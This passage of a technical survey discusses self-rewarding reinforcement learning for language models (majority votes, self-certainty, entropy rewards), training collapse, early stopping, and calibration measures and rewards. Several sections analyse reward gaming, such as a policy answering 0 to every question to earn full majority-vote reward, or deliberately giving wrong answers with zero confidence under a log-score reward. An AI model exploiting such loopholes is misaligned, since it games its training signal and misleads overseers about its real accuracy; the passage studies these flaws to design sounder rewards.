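For each question, a small classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right, using the policy's internal activations, the lengths of the outputs and how the votes split. The program keeps the majority answers with the highest estimated reliability, about 10% to 25% of the total, and gives less weight to the less reliable ones among them. For the remaining questions, another classifier estimates how much a wrong majority answer would distort the update. The program obtains correct answers for the questions with the greatest estimated distortion, up to 20% of all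 questions, and discards the rest.

The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests for Qwen3 base models. "Worst votes corrected" means the researchers used the answers to find the most damaging votes, which would be impossible in practice.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority votes (TTRL) | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Votes, with a random 20% corrected | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
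| Votes, with the worst 20% corrected | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Correct answers for every question | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Using correct answers for a random fifth of the questions made almost no difference when training still used votes for the rest. CARE did much better with the same number of correct answers. It also beat the method that used those answers to find the worst votes, although that method kept all the other votes, whether or not they were right.

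Discarding data therefore seems to matter at least as much as acquiring answers. CARE ignores more than half of the questions at each step. In a separate comparison, most of the simpler methods also improved when they trained only on the acquired answers and dropped the votes.

The gain was larger on logic puzzles about who is lying. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.8% before training and 3.6% after training on majority votes. With CARE it scored 21.0%, about the same as when it trained with all the correct answers. A model that is almost always wrong produces few useful majorities to learn from. On mathematics, the same model needed correct answers for 40% of the questions to match training with all of them.

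These results strongly support mixing in some outside information. The cost in harder fields is less clear, because 20% of a large training set is still a lot of labels, and the questions with unreliable votes may also be those on which expert answers are most expensive.

### Filtering responses by their certainty

Lu and colleagues introduced Selective Internal Feedback in October 2026 to avoid collapse without using correct answers. It keeps self-certainty as the signal, but an output must have higher self-certainty than competing outputs across most of its tokens, so that a few very certain passages can't determine the result.

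Only outputs of at least 550 tokens are eligible. The program sorts the tokens of each output from most to least certain, takes ten windows of 100 tokens spread evenly over this ranking, and averages the self-certainty in each window. One output beats another if it scores higher in at least eight of the ten windows. An output earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible outputs for the same question, and 0 otherwise. With eight eligible outputs, it has to beat six of the other seven. The model isn't updated on a question if all the eligible outputs get the same reward.

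Lu and colleagues trained three models on MATH and averaged accuracy over 12 mathematics and science tests. They report results for their method from the end of training, but results for the other trained models from their best checkpoints, which favors those models.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Intuitor | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
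| Majority votes (TTRL) | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Selective Internal Feedback | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| Correct answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

Accuracy stayed stable in these runs. With Qwen3-1.7B, the average over the 12 tests was 46.6% at the checkpoint that did best in validation and 45.3% at the end of training. Simpler changes to Intuitor did not keep accuracy stable. Rewarding the two most self-certain outputs in each group raised the same model's accuracy on held-out MATH problems to 75.9% at step 20, but accuracy fell to 6.1% by the end. Randomly ignoring 40% of the outputs slowed the decline, but final accuracy was still only 15.1%.

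However, the runs lasted only 115 steps. He and colleagues used the same number of problems per batch, and their most stable settings took about 1,000 steps to collapse, so a method that survives 115 steps may only have postponed the collapse. Lu and colleagues also tested training on the benchmark questions themselves and found the gains lasted for all 80 steps, but those runs were also too short to show whether collapse had been prevented.

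The method also beat training on correct answers with both Qwen models, which is surprising because self-certainty should contain less information about correctness. Some of the gain may come from general changes in how the models answer, such as the preference for outputs of at least 550 tokens. A random-reward control with the same filters would help separate the effect of these changes from that of the certainty signal. With Llama, the method gained 1.5 points but did worse than majority voting.

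The filter selects correct outputs only slightly more often than random selection would. At the end of training, 73.3% of the outputs it kept were correct, compared with 71.1% of all outputs. Nothing prevents the policy from becoming very certain of wrong answers across all ten windows, because the remaining signal still comes from the policy.

### Stopping in time

Early stopping takes fewer resources than either method. It keeps the best policy from before the reward fails, without trying to prevent the eventual failure. Shafayat and colleagues needed correct answers for only 1% of their training set to choose when to stop.

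The right time to stop training varies too much between runs to set in advance. In He and colleagues' experiments, collapse came after 20 steps with very small updates, by step 40 with the Llama 3.1 8B base model, and after about 1,000 steps with the most stable settings. The decline can also be quick. When Lu and colleagues rewarded the two most self-certain outputs, accuracy dropped from 75.9% to 69.0% in the ten steps after the peak.

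The reward alone doesn't reliably show whether accuracy is improving. A majority-vote reward close to 1 can mean that the policy now gives the same wrong answer to every problem, but the healthy runs on 32 problems reached it too. A sudden change in output length or a sharp drop in entropy is a useful warning, though training on correct answers also lowers entropy. Testing the policy every few steps on even 100 labelled questions would fairly reliably detect a fall in accuracy of ten points or more. Early stopping can preserve most of the gain from sharpening, though it can't increase the maximum gain.

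### What a reference answer changes

Majority voting creates a feedback loop because the policy supplies both the answers and the label. Suppose a wrong answer starts with a 40% share and the right one with 25%. The table applies the ideal update with $\beta = 1$, using the majority answer as the label in one column and a correct reference answer from the dataset in the other.

| Updates | Share of the right answer, majority label | Share of the right answer, reference label |
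|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.87 |

Confidence rewards and rewards based on a reference answer both make the policy more certain, but with the second kind, the policy becomes more certain of the reference answer. A wrong answer's initial lead no longer matters, because answers get no reward for being popular.

The table uses a reward of 0 or 1. VeriFree replaces this with the probability of the reference answer. This doesn't restore the loop, because the policy still computes the score but can't change which answer counts. A policy that answers 0 to every question would get a perfect majority-vote reward, but under VeriFree it would get almost no reward on a question whose reference answer is 14. Padding the trace with an already solved problem would raise the reward only if it made 14 more probable.

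A wrong reference answer would teach the policy a mistake, but the number of wrong references stays the same throughout training. A drifting policy, by contrast, can turn correct majority votes into wrong ones and then learn from them. This fits Shafayat and colleagues' finding that training on fixed votes stayed stable.

Even with correct references, a likelihood reward is limited by the traces the policy writes. If the policy never writes a trace that makes the reference answer, 14, likely, the reward has no good trace to reinforce. VeriFree's answer term can still teach the policy to write 14 without a sound derivation.

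## What these rewards do to a model's calibration

Using a correct reference answer in the reward keeps a policy from just becoming more confident in whatever it already preferred, but the policy can still end up more confident than its accuracy justifies. Accuracy scores don't show this, because they count a wrong answer the same whether the policy gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. The difference matters to a doctor or lawyer deciding which answers to check.

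### Ranking answers and matching their accuracy

Confidence can be informative in two ways. It can rank answers, with right ones tending to score higher than wrong ones, which AUC measures (papers on calibration usually write AUROC). It can also match the frequency of being right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. This second property is calibration. To measure it, researchers usually sort $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

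$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here acc is the share of correct answers in a bin and conf is the average confidence. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 35 are right, and 50 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 30 are right. The gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.2 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.10.

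If training raises the two confidence levels to 0.99 and 0.95 without changing any answers, the ECE rises to 0.32. The AUC stays at 0.55 because the ranking of the answers by confidence is the same. If the model instead gave every answer a confidence of 0.65, which is its overall accuracy, the ECE would be zero but the AUC would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

### The confidence each reward favours

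Suppose a policy has narrowed a certain kind of question down to two answers. The first is right for 60% of such questions and the second for 40%, and the policy can't tell which questions are which. It gives the first answer probability $q$. The expected rewards are

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q), \qquad 0.6\log q + 0.4\log(1-q), \qquad q\log q + (1-q)\log(1-q)$$

for the probability of the reference answer, its log-probability, and negative entropy.

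| $q$ | Probability | Log-probability | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.48 | −0.75 | −0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | −0.98 | −0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | −1.85 | −0.06 |

The probability reward rises until $q = 1$. The log-probability reward is highest at $q = 0.6$, where its derivative, $0.6/q - 0.4/(1-q)$, is zero. This makes it a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when the stated probability is the true one.

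The entropy reward doesn't depend on the true frequency of 60%. It is highest at $q = 0$ and $q = 1$, so a policy that starts with $q$ above 0.5 moves towards certainty in the first answer, and one that starts below 0.5 moves towards certainty in the second. Majority voting has the same two end points.

A checker that gives 0 or 1 also encourages overconfidence. The policy writes the first answer with probability $q$, so its expected reward is again $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with a reward for correct answers, and its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, the ECE restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

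They also offer a proof that 0/1 rewards push all the probability onto a single output. That claim is too strong, because a policy that spreads its probability over several correct outputs earns the same reward. The weaker conclusion that nothing in the reward discourages certainty still holds.

The best evidence on likelihood rewards comes from Kwiatkowski and colleagues, who found much lower perplexity after training on log-probability than after training on probability. Greedy accuracy was nearly the same, so most of the perplexity gap probably reflects a difference in confidence, but they did not measure expected calibration error (ECE).

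The argument also assumes that the policy can't tell the questions apart. A policy trained repeatedly on the same questions can memorise their answers, and then even the log reward is highest when the policy is certain. That certainty may carry over to new questions, where it isn't justified.

### How GRPO can undo the benefit of a log reward

A proper scoring rule does not guarantee calibration if the training algorithm distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events and rewarded each model with the log-probability it had assigned to the actual outcome. One experiment used a toy model and 20 categories of question with known frequencies. The other used Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell.

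| Algorithm | ECE, toy model | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was almost identical in all these runs. In the toy experiment, the model trained with ordinary GRPO gave the highest available probability to every event that was more likely than not and the lowest to every other event.

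Suppose an event happens 60% of the time, and half of a group of outputs predict 0.6 while the other half predict 0.9. The 0.9 prediction scores 0.20 above the group's average when the event happens and 0.69 below it when it doesn't. Its average advantage is 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.69, or −0.16, so training should discourage it. GRPO reverses this by dividing by the standard deviation, which turns the differences into +1 and −1. The average advantage becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so training favours the 0.9 prediction.

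The same distortion should affect a log-probability reward for reasoning traces. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used RLOO, which avoids it. Their gradient also contains the answer term, which doesn't pass through the advantage. A method that combined a log reward with GRPO and left out the answer term would have neither protection.

### What Intuitor's test on MATH500 measured

Zhao and colleagues tested whether self-certainty still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones after training. They compared the self-certainty of each model's right and wrong answers to MATH500 with a Mann–Whitney U test. Self-certainty separated the two groups better for Intuitor than for the model trained with GRPO on correct answers. Both models were more self-certain overall than the base model.

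This is good evidence about ranking. The Mann–Whitney statistic divided by the number of right–wrong pairs is the AUC. The test uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave the result unchanged, and the test can't detect overconfidence. Self-certainty can't detect it by itself either, because it is a divergence that can reach values like 90 or 100, not a probability that can be compared with accuracy.

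A higher average self-certainty doesn't show that a model has become better at assessing itself, because it could rise equally for right and wrong answers, though Zhao and colleagues interpret GRPO's higher average this way. The separation in self-certainty between right and wrong answers is better evidence, but it compares answers to different questions, so part of it may reflect the model being surer on easy problems. The training reward compares answers to the same question, which are harder to tell apart. Separation after a short run also may not last, since Lu and colleagues saw accuracy fall to zero while self-certainty rose.

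Prabhudesai and colleagues conclude that models trained with RENT's entropy reward are "well-calibrated overall" because confidence and accuracy rose together during training. But both can rise while calibration gets worse. For example, if accuracy rose from 40% to 50% while confidence rose from 80% to 99%, the gap between them would grow from 40 to 49 points. Prabhudesai and colleagues also warn that overconfidence could make the method "fail catastrophically", but they don't report calibration error, which would show how close their models came to this.

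### Calibration error after training on confidence

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, did measure it. Their method, RLSF, starts with a frozen model and a question. The program takes the ten most probable first tokens and continues each one greedily, which gives ten responses. It then finds the final answer in each response and computes the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position. If the top token has a probability of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.05, the gap is 0.85.

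The program ranks the responses by this gap and treats the more confident ones as preferred. One version trains a reward model on these preferences and uses it to train the policy with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a second model to estimate the baseline. The other version trains the policy directly on the preferences with DPO. The table gives accuracy and ECE as percentages.

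| Model and test | Accuracy, before → PPO | ECE before | ECE, PPO | ECE, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.4 → 78.1 | 20.8 | 18.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7 → 58.6 | 42.9 | 41.9 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1 → 98.8 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6 → 88.1 | 12.2 | 12.5 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0 → 97.0 | 16.1 | 5.1 | 18.8 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5 → 61.1 | 25.1 | 19.6 | 30.9 |

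With PPO, calibration improved in four of the six cases and worsened slightly in two. With DPO, it worsened in five. Both versions used preferences made the same way, so a preference for confident answers doesn't by itself determine whether calibration improves.

The two largest improvements under PPO are compatible with the scoring-rule argument, although the PPO results look like a counterexample to it. On ARC Easy, Gemma answered 97% of questions correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 3 points of its 16-point ECE. The rest was underconfidence, so becoming more certain was the right correction. Phi-2's ECE fell by 5.5 points while its accuracy rose by 6.7. If Phi-2 was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, and it hardly changed, from 79.6% before training to 80.8% after.

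In one counterexample, a model was asked what one gains by thinking hard about a new subject. It chose "fatigue" over "knowledge" both before and after training, but its probability for the wrong answer fell from 0.993 to 0.712. This may be because PPO's reward model scores the text of a response, so the policy gets a higher reward for confident wording, not for certainty itself.

RLSF also left models better calibrated than URM, a conventional reward model trained on human preferences. After PPO with URM, ECE was higher than before in all four arithmetic comparisons, reaching 17.8% for Gemma on GSM8K. Van Niekerk and colleagues caution that RLSF may reinforce errors when a model is confidently wrong about facts. They tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters.

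### Votes, agreement and repeated self-training

With majority voting, the natural measure of confidence is the share of samples that agree. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that this share tracked correctness across 36 combinations of models and datasets, but notes that the share isn't itself a probability of being right.

Training on votes can destroy this information. In the earlier example, the policy's most common answer has a 40% share and is right for half of the questions, so agreement understates accuracy by 10 points, an ECE of 0.10. Sharpening the policy until that share reaches 50% would make the calibration perfect. If training continues until every sample agrees, as in the sharpening that He and colleagues describe, the ECE rises to 0.50 and agreement no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, even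 though single attempts are right more often than before.

The most careful measurements come from self-training without reinforcement learning. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 factual questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. After each round they tested it on the same 600 multiple-choice questions. Before the first round, the model was already overconfident, averaging 96% confidence but only 57% accuracy, so they corrected its probabilities before measuring how far later rounds drifted.

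Accuracy barely changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%, and neither did AUROC, which went from 0.711 to 0.704. Average confidence drifted to about 5 points above accuracy. The ranking got worse among the most confident answers, where it matters most. Accuracy on the fifth of questions the model was surest about fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

A model can learn from its own outputs without this drift. If it trains once on exact samples from its own distribution, the expected update is zero, because each output appears on average as often as the model predicts. Sumit and colleagues traced most of the drift to training on each answer twice, and the rest to a sampling rule that left out unlikely tokens. Confidence rewards give more weight to confident samples by design, so their expected update is not zero even when the model trains once on exact samples.

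The drift was also easy to correct. Sumit and colleagues rescaled the model's probabilities so that their average entropy matched that of the corrected starting model. This needed labels only once, at the start. In all but one of their variants, it brought the ECE within 0.01 of what they could reach with labels in every round. A similar correction might work after training with a confidence reward, but it couldn't restore a lost ranking.

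Overconfidence can also grow when a model revises its answers without any training. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), two Llama-based models repeatedly criticised and revised their answers to questions from 57 subjects, and their ECE tended to rise with each round. Fine-tuning on self-correction examples improved the weaker model's calibration but worsened the stronger one's. The abstract recommends recalibrating after every round, but the introduction reports the lowest ECE from recalibrating once at the end, so the best schedule is unclear.

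### Rewards with a term for calibration

A more direct approach is to have the policy state its confidence and reward it for being accurate about that too. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced the standard version, RLCR. The policy gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and earns

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, another proper scoring rule. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward works out to $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. The policy does best by stating $q = p$, and then by raising $p$. With $p = 0.6$, honesty earns 0.36 and claiming certainty earns 0.20.

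*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that replacing the Brier score with a log score would create a loophole. With $p = 0.6$, an honest policy would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a policy that deliberately gave a wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The log-probability reward for reference answers doesn't have this loophole, because the policy can't choose which answer the program scores.

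These rewards have had mixed success in practice. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a 437-step GRPO run with such a reward. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%, though the runs were only lightly tuned. *EmoCaliber* (2025) trained a model to recognise emotions in images, and most of its confidence values also ended up above 0.9 under standard GRPO. The paper suggests that dividing by the standard deviation is a likely cause.

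Training can also improve calibration (ECE) while making confidence worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers (AUROC), as happened with three such methods in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The models produced few different confidence values for each question, which limits what training can reinforce. First fine-tuning them to use a wider range of values improved both measures.

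Ma, Wen and colleagues argue that combining the correctness and calibration rewards causes a conflict. In an overconfident model, making confident outputs more likely usually raises accuracy, but it also raises confidence that is already too high. Their method, DCPO, therefore applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. The target for the stated confidence depends partly on the group's accuracy, so if five of eight samples are right, the stated confidence should be close to 0.63. For Qwen3-8B, DCPO lowered the ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and kept accuracy level with GRPO's.

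*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) calibrates agreement among samples instead of a stated confidence number. An answer that shares its meaning with other samples earns more if it is correct and less if it is wrong. If six of eight samples gave the same wrong answer, majority voting would reward all six, while this reward would penalise them for agreeing.

All of these methods require checking whether the policy's own answer is right, so using them outside mathematics reintroduces the verifier. The log-probability reward is unusual because it encourages calibration with only a reference answer.

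### Learning to say "unsure"

A policy can also learn to say it is unsure when its samples disagree. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) groups sampled answers by meaning and rewards the policy for saying "sure" when an answer belongs to a large group and "unsure" when it belongs to a small one. This trains the policy to report how much its samples agree, which helps only as long as answers that agree are more likely to be correct. A policy that answers 0 to every question could say "sure" each time and receive the full reward.

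*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) avoids that feedback loop by taking the signal from a frozen model. It fine-tunes the model to abstain on facts whose tokens the frozen version gave low probability. On six models, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of abstention training that used correctness labels. The method could not flag facts that a model got wrong with high confidence.

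It relies on the model's confidence before training has distorted it. The obvious follow-up is to train a model with entropy, self-certainty or votes as the reward and test whether its token probabilities still identify its hallucinations. No one seems to have done this or compared ECE across the main likelihood and confidence rewards on one model. Both would be easy to add to existing experiments, since they need only the saved models and a few hundred labelled questions.
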